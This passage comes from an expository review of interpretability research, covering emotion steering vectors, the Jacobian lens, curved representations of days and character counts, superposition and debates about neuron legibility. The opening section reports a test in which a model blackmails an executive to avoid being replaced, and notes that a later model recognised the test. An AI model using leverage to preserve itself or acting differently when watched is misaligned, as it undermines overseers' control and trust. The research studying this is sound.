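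The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Changing one digit in a prompt, so that the user reported taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol rather than 1,000 mg, raised the projection onto the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The arrangement of the vectors also matches human ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues give this match little weight, because simple word embeddings might show the same pattern.

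The more important evidence comes from steering. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, the model plays an email assistant at a company that is about to replace it, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the average length of the activations, raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector gave 0%, and subtracting it gave 66%. The test used an early version of the model because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

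The opposite effects of adding and subtracting make it unlikely that the vectors simply disrupt the model. The link between an emotion and the behaviour is less clear, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. The "angry" vector increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at higher strength, because the model began to expose the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage. An emotion can also have more than one direction. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion are nearly orthogonal to those for the same emotion in the other speaker.

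### The Jacobian lens

All of these methods need labelled examples of each concept. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead produces a direction for every token in the vocabulary at once. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much a small change in each coordinate of the activation h at a middle layer changes each coordinate of the activation at the last layer. The Jacobian differs between contexts, so the method averages it over 1,000 texts, many token positions, and the effects on both the current token and later ones. This gives one matrix J per layer.

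To read an activation, the lens skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's final matrix to Jh. If we leave out a normalisation step, the score for the token y is

γ(y) · Jh = (Jᵀγ(y)) · h,

where γ(y) is again the token's vector in the final matrix. So Jᵀγ(y) is a direction in the middle layer that, on average, disposes the model to say y now or later. The definition by Park and colleagues applied only at the last layer, and J carries the same token vectors back to earlier ones. An older method, the logit lens, uses γ(y) unchanged at every layer, which works poorly in the early layers because the model's coordinates change along the way.

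The directions often reveal steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped only the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

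To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than exchanging the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer.

A direction can also be readable when the model isn't using it for its current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task. After the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An intervention therefore shows that the model uses a direction for the task tested, but the same direction may play no role in other tasks.

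Another experiment is relevant to the difference of means. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts by averaging, then split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In a task where the model is asked to think of an item and then name it, swapping concepts along this part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped them along the remainder. Most of an averaged vector may therefore have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

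The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in a commentary that Anthropic published together with Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In October 2026 Anthropic described a refined version of the lens, which computes separate Jacobians for different clusters of activations and gives little weight to the noisy ones. It recovers intermediate steps more reliably and still needs only one linear map per layer.

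### Directions that do not carry over

A probe that does well on held-out examples may not have learned the intended concept if those examples come from the same source as its training data. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect emotions that a character feels but may not show. On held-out dialogues, it chose the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of scene, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had hardly any emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

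In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a direction that mostly tracked a correlated feature instead of the intended concept. One of their concepts was grammatical number, with singular subjects such as "The boy" and plural ones such as "The boys". Some subjects had a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of plural subjects had such a clause and 95% of singular subjects did not. In GPT-2, the difference-of-means direction classified number with 93% accuracy on new examples with the same imbalance. Accuracy fell to 50% when clauses were equally common in both groups and to 6% when the imbalance was reversed. A probe that detected only relative clauses would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%, so the supposed direction for number was almost entirely a direction for clauses. A standard linear probe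 did little better, scoring 19% on the reversed data.

GPT-2 may still have a direction for number. Karlekar and colleagues propose a method, CARE, that uses labels for both the concept and the context to learn one direction shared by all contexts, plus a correction at right angles to it for each context. In GPT-2, the shared direction alone was still about 85% accurate on the reversed data. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, where the context was whether the request was direct or disguised, its accuracy was only 45% to 52%. The method may have failed to find a common direction there, or the model may represent the concept differently in the two contexts. The training sets were also far more lopsided than a careful researcher would choose, so the experiment shows how badly a direction can fail but doesn't measure how often this happens.

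Steering did not reliably expose the problem, because a direction may steer a model and still be useless as a probe. The difference of means that scored 6% as a probe in GPT-2 still steered the model towards the other verb form, though in Gemma-2B it failed at both probing and steering. Karlekar and colleagues also tested the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues on new prompts in Gemma-2B. The direction strongly affected refusals but separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance.

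Further training can also move a direction within the same model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, before and after reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The concept was whether a prompt called for reasoning or factual recall, tested with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. Before the reinforcement learning, the difference of means classified 99.75% of the prompts correctly, the same as a full linear probe. Afterwards, a newly fitted probe still reached 99.5%, but the old and new differences of means had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, with a low of 0.17 near the middle of the model.

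A similarity of 0.45 is still far above that of two random directions, so reinforcement learning rotated the direction without replacing it. It is less clear what the direction represents. A probe trained on random labels scored 49%, which is chance, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompts was 96% accurate. The direction may separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia, and Nabi did not intervene on it to test whether the model uses it. In either case, the rotation is a problem for anyone who keeps using a direction extracted earlier in training, and Nabi recommends estimating it again as the model changes.

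## Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts have values that repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week, or that span a long range, such as a count from 1 to 150. Language models represent the values of several such concepts along curves, which require more than one direction.

### Days and months in circles

Any two features span a plane, so a researcher who finds a pattern in a plane still has to show that it is one feature and not two. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it either splits into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or is a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates separates it in either of these ways.

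"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the activations reconstructed from each group alone. For three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the reconstructed activations formed circles. One circle had the days of the week in order, another the months, and the third the years of the 20th century. All three groups ranked in the top 28 by irreducibility score. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

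They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 day questions right, and Mistral got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8, so a model can have the circular representation without being able to do the task. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

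They also set Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed on the side of Monday nearer to Tuesday, the kind of continuity Olah proposed as a sign of a multidimensional feature.

### Why "two days later" is a rotation

Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Wednesday is then at (−0.22, 0.97) and Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97). Two days correspond to two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103°. Rotating a point (x, y) by this angle gives

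(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y).

For Saturday, this is (0.05 + 0.94, −0.21 + 0.21) ≈ (1, 0), which is Monday. The same matrix works for every other day.

Steering cannot move every day two days later, because it adds the same vector whatever the starting day. Moving from Monday to Wednesday requires adding (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Saturday to Monday requires adding (1.22, 0.97). These differences sum to zero over all seven days, so a difference of means for "two days later" gives no direction.

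A single direction also fails if the model can use only linear operations. Such an operation would turn the day, stored as one number a, into ca + b. Moving ahead two days seven times covers exactly two weeks, so it must lead back to the same day. That requires c⁷ = 1, so c = 1, and then 7b = 0, so b = 0. The operation would therefore never change the day. A nonlinear layer could still manage with one number, by adding 2 and subtracting 7 whenever the result is too large, so the circle is a convenient way to store days but not a necessary one.

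### Ordinary addition instead of rotation

Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but doesn't seem to add months by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but the model combines the two inputs at the last token, in layer 18, and Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

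They tested this by copying the part of the activation that holds the sum from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and never produced a month. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, this test recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month rather than from the addition.

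For the addition, the model uses a separate set of circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It represents a sum by its position on each circle, so 14 and 4 share a position on the circle with period 10. Only 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation, and ablating them lowered the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

These results narrow the earlier claim but are consistent with the intervention results that supported it. Moving a day around the circle at an early layer changes which day the model takes as input, but it doesn't show how the model computes with that day afterwards. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

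### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Anthropic first published this work in October 2025. The model isn't given the length of each token, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

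A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count after layer 1, but this doesn't show that a single direction represents the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can succeed on such a curve if one direction tracks progress along it, as height does on a spiral staircase. The probes for places and dates in Llama-2 don't rule out a similarly curved representation.

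The model uses this curve. Ablating its six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Within these six dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. On a straight line, 150 positions would either lie too close together to tell apart or require some very long vectors, while 150 orthogonal directions would take up too much space. The second reason is that a curve makes comparison easy. An attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, this would be their product, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are equal. If they are angles c and w on a circle, the dot product is

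cos c cos w + sin c sin w = cos(c − w),

which is largest when they match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to the point where a few characters remain. The real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this. The highest cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths is about 0.25 in the residual stream and almost 1 after the head has transformed them. Several heads use different offsets, because one of them alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

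The same curve can also be described in terms of latents. In a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, ten latents respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. For most character counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Gurnee and colleagues consider the curve the simpler description, but they needed the latents to find it. Their first attempt used only probes and failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

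### Activations as sums of curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the linear representation hypothesis to cover such cases. They model an activation as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a point on one concept manifold, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and f places that point in activation space. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a ray, the activation is the usual sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold description as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

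In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, researchers found a circle for days, a helix for years, and a bowl-like surface for colours. To test whether the model uses these shapes, they computed the centroid, or average activation, for each value of a concept. They then moved an activation in small straight steps from one centroid to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly from one day to the next. This shows that these activations influence the answer, but not that following the curve matters, because the test didn't include a path across the middle of the circle.

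Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made that comparison in the same model for weekdays, months, letters and ages. When they moved along a fitted curve, the probability passed through the values in order. When they moved in a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. They also measured how far the model's output probabilities deviated from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Across the four tasks, it was smaller on curved paths by a factor of 2.8 on average.

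The circle with radius 1 suggests why. The point halfway between Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) is (0.05, 0.22), which is less than a quarter as far from the center as either day, so an activation there barely represents any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model represents a bell curve of possible numbers. Steering the curve's mean from 300 towards 700 in a straight line made the curve too wide by the time the mean reached 500, while steering along the manifold kept its shape.

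Straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so adding a vector can still change the representation of Monday into that of Thursday, but the straight path fails at the values in between.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from directions, so it isn't obvious what it will do with a circle. Two latents could be enough. Their values cannot be negative, but the SAE can correct for this by subtracting a constant:

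(cos θ, sin θ) = (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1) − (1, 1).

The same two latents then reconstruct every day of the week, and their values change smoothly from one day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture". It requires a fixed group of latents that can reconstruct the whole manifold, with no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

The SAE could instead cover the circle with local detectors, such as one latent for each day. This requires more latents in total, but only one is active at a time, which suits a method that rewards sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues call the result shattering when the detectors hardly overlap. Dilution is a mixed regime in which many redundant latents cover overlapping parts of the curve. Several latents are active for any one day, and no small group of them represents the whole week.

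Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a suitable group of latents, the reconstruction error is low, and any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with one latent per day of the week would exceed this limit, because neighbouring days on a perfect circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The proof also assumes an idealised way of choosing the active latents, which a trained SAE only approximates.

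An initial experiment tested SAEs on artificial data made by adding up four shapes at a time from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the shapes best when it used about four latents at once. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with many more, it spread them thinly across latents.

The analysis covered five types of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, limited to SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions a manifold occupies, which is the sign of dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without representing a curved concept as one unit, and a latent that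 looks like a feature for "Tuesday" may be one piece of a manifold for the days of the week. SAEs can also divide the same curve in many ways, which may be one reason why SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents.

To identify which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents raises or lowers each other's activity. The model accounts for how often each latent is active and for the influence of the other latents. Capture gives positive links within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often latents are active together. The similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did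 not separate them clearly. Without labels, the method also found a previously unknown manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the test used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround because dilution blurs the links it relies on.

### Hierarchies as overlapping regions

A concept can also need several directions because it combines several attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and that an object has the attribute if its activation v satisfies v · d ≥ τ. Each attribute divides the activation space in two, and a concept is the region where all its conditions hold. For example, if the conditions for "bird" are flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" adds hunting, then the eagle region lies inside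 the bird region. Combining the conditions of two concepts gives a narrower concept, while the smallest concept that covers both is more general. Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice.

Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet, a database of word meanings, using attributes labelled by GPT-4o. In three language models, directions and thresholds recovered the attributes with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 70% to 83%, while random directions scored 45% to 50%. Scores for predicting whether one concept includes another ranged from 57% to 77%.

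We learn little about language models from the theorem that a lattice exists, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces one. The evidence is how well single directions separate the attributes, and Xiong didn't intervene on those directions to test whether the models use them. The proposal extends the linear representation hypothesis to hierarchies without challenging it, since every attribute still has one direction.

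### Can curves and addition coexist?

The circles count against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are compatible with Olah's definition of linearity, which requires only that features add and scale. If the angry sentence in French is about Tuesday, its activation simply gains a term for the day:

h = a(cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂) + b v₁ + c v₂,

where θ is the day's angle, a is its strength, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions for French and anger. Engels and colleagues say explicitly that they dispute only the one-dimensional part of the hypothesis.

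The circle for days of the week could still be described with one-dimensional features, by counting cos θ and sin θ as two features. Their sum would be the same, but neither would mean much alone, and rotating the axes would give another pair that works equally well. Giving each day its own direction is more natural, but the continuity between days counts against it, so a single circular feature is the simpler description. The test for irreducibility is purely statistical, so it can't show that the model uses the circle as a single feature.

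One kind of evidence against addition and scaling would be a vector whose meaning changes with its length. Mistral's representations of weekdays did not show this, since the model's answers depended on the angle. Bhalla and colleagues mention a possible example, the "onion-like" representations that Róbert Csordás and others reported in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored tokens from different positions at different scales rather than in different directions. Lengthening such a vector can change which position it refers to. It is unclear how far this applies to transformers, which rescale the activation vector before each layer, making its overall length a poor place to store information.

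Another sign would be a feature whose contribution depends on which other features are present. If French and anger simply add, then

h(angry, French) − h(calm, French) = h(angry, English) − h(calm, English).

If the two sides differ, and the difference affects the model's behaviour, addition has failed for these two features. Karlekar and colleagues may have found such a case in Qwen2.5-7B, where their method could not find a common direction for direct and disguised harmful requests. But a defender of the additive claim can always make the sum correct again by adding a third feature, "anger in French", that is active only when both are present. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features, so correcting them all this way could require far more features than the original set. The additive claim can be tested only if its defenders limit how many features they may add, and the evidence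 against it would be strong if most combinations needed their own feature.

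## Superposition and neurons with several meanings

Researchers mostly stopped interpreting neurons one at a time because so many seemed to be polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars.

Olah and colleagues also found a circuit, meaning a group of connected neurons, that suggested why such neurons exist. One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron that detects only cars, and the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since the model already had a neuron just for cars, Olah and colleagues inferred that the mixing served a purpose. Mixing leaves more neurons free for other tasks, and a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. They named this superposition, a term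 that now covers any case in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, including in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

### A toy model

It is hard to test this idea in a real network because nobody has a complete list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by inventing the features. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A small network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

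h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one feature, and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance, which stands for how useful the feature would be to a real model.

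In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 70% as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones at angles other than 90°. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity.

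Three equally important features in two dimensions show how this works. The best arrangement is three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with x = (1, 0, 0), then h = (1, 0) and

WᵀWx = (1, −0.5, −0.5).

The ReLU removes the negative numbers, which gives back exactly (1, 0, 0), something no linear readout of these three directions can do.

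If the first two features are active, x = (1, 1, 0) and

WᵀWx = (0.5, 0.5, −1),

which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The network identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the output is zero. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, so these errors hardly matter. When each is active half the time, two or more coincide in 50% of inputs.

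Elhage and colleagues call the overlap between feature directions interference. Negative interference causes no error when a single feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Removing positive interference requires a negative bias. For example, five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, where neighbouring unit vectors are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. A negative bias can push that 0.31 below zero, but it also weakens the active feature, so the network learns longer vectors to compensate.

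The −0.5 entries in WᵀW also look like connections between features, although the features are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general instead of one input at a time.

### The switch from dropping features to packing them

In the simplest case, a network has one dimension for two features. It can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Suppose the biases are zero, each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and the features have importance 1 and I, where I is at most 1.

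Dropping the less important feature costs Ip/3 on average, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. Packing costs nothing unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². The network then stores only their difference, so each feature comes back too small by the lesser of the two values, and the square of that value averages 1/6. The total cost is (1 + I)p²/6. Packing is therefore better if

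p < 2I/(1 + I).

If the two features are equally important, packing is better at any p below 1. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, packing is better only when the features are active less than 18% of the time, because otherwise the interference damages the first feature too much.

Elhage and colleagues found a sharp boundary of this kind in both their calculations and trained networks. They call it a phase change because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other, as water does when it freezes. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, they found further jumps between geometric shapes. A feature takes up half a dimension in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle, and two fifths in a pentagon. They suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

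### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. It has room for many more if their cosine similarities only need to stay between −ε and ε, where ε is a small number. For two random directions, the chance of exceeding this limit is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If this is below 1, at least one set of N directions must have no such pair. It is therefore always possible to fit about

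N = e^(dε²/4)

directions, a number that grows exponentially with d.

With 4,096 dimensions, as in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2. It guarantees fewer directions in smaller spaces. With 512 dimensions and ε = 0.2, it guarantees only 167, fewer than the 512 that can all be at right angles to each other.

The number of features active at once is a much tighter limit. If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, they add noise of about √(k/d) to the reading of any one feature. In 4,096 dimensions, 40 active features add noise of about 0.1, while 1,000 add about 0.5, half the strength of the feature itself. A model can therefore store very many features in superposition only if few are active at once.

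### Indirect evidence in real networks

The toy model proves that superposition can occur under fairly natural conditions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results would generalise to real networks, where researchers have had to infer superposition from its expected effects.

Polysemantic neurons are one such effect, but they have other possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, the simplest being that features may be at right angles without lining up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions and a rotation would separate them.

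Sparse autoencoders, developed largely as a remedy for superposition, provide a different kind of evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the image model and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons help to represent interpretable features. This could also happen if the features were only rotated relative to the neurons and did not outnumber them. In the later layers it studied, the autoencoder had eight times as many latents as there were neurons, so it could find more directions than the layer had dimensions whether or not the model used them all.

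The case for superposition is stronger for the residual stream because it has to represent so much. The smallest LLaMA-2 model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. This does not prove superposition, since tokens could share a smaller number of underlying features, such as "plural" or "French".

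In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

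### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence from InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the car circuit in 2019 and co-wrote the paper that presented it. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Cammarata disputes that the several things a neuron responds to are unrelated. In what he calls recursive generalization, a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the beginning and end of this process would think that the neuron mixed unrelated things. On this account, features share a neuron because they are related, rather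 than because they rarely interfere, as superposition predicts.

In the new account, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi, 高允毅, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the noses of cars among the images that excite the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared shape after generating images to excite the neuron. Cammarata blames the method, because ImageNet, the training set, has so many cats and dogs that an algorithm searching for the most exciting image tends to add fur and whiskers. His team instead generated images that activate the neuron in much the way real images do, and also looked at what inhibits it.

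Gao reports that the supposed dog neurons in the car circuit actually detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The team traced the signal and ablated connections to see where it went. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form. If this is correct, it removes the example for which the term "superposition" was introduced, but not the toy model or the arguments about the residual stream.

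### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata also tested whether InceptionV1's late layers were hard to interpret because of its design. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several.

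According to Gao, the harshest test reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered a wider range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The superposition hypothesis seems to predict that the ten neurons would each represent unrelated features instead.

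This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence against the toy model, which predicts packing only for sparse features. Curves are common in images, so merging or dropping features in an early layer may work better than packing them. Testing a similar shortage in a layer that represents rare objects would be more informative.

### Neurons in language models

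Cammarata recalls that an automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in language models by its most generous measure. He now treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

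Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single thing. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A broad enough label can make almost any mixture look coherent, so a better test is whether people can use the label to predict what the neuron does.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given an AI-written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it,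 though the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

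Looking at a neuron's output can also show what its seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

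### Replies to the essay

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes sharply divided reactions to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

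In the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Legible neurons therefore don't make a model's answer easy to explain, since hundreds of thousands may contribute to each token. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one permanently active expert untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with 7.8% in the companion paper. inneratom-ai plans to test next whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

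A description of what a neuron responds to may work on ordinary text but fail on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, and suggests testing on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety training.

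### What would follow for dictionary learning

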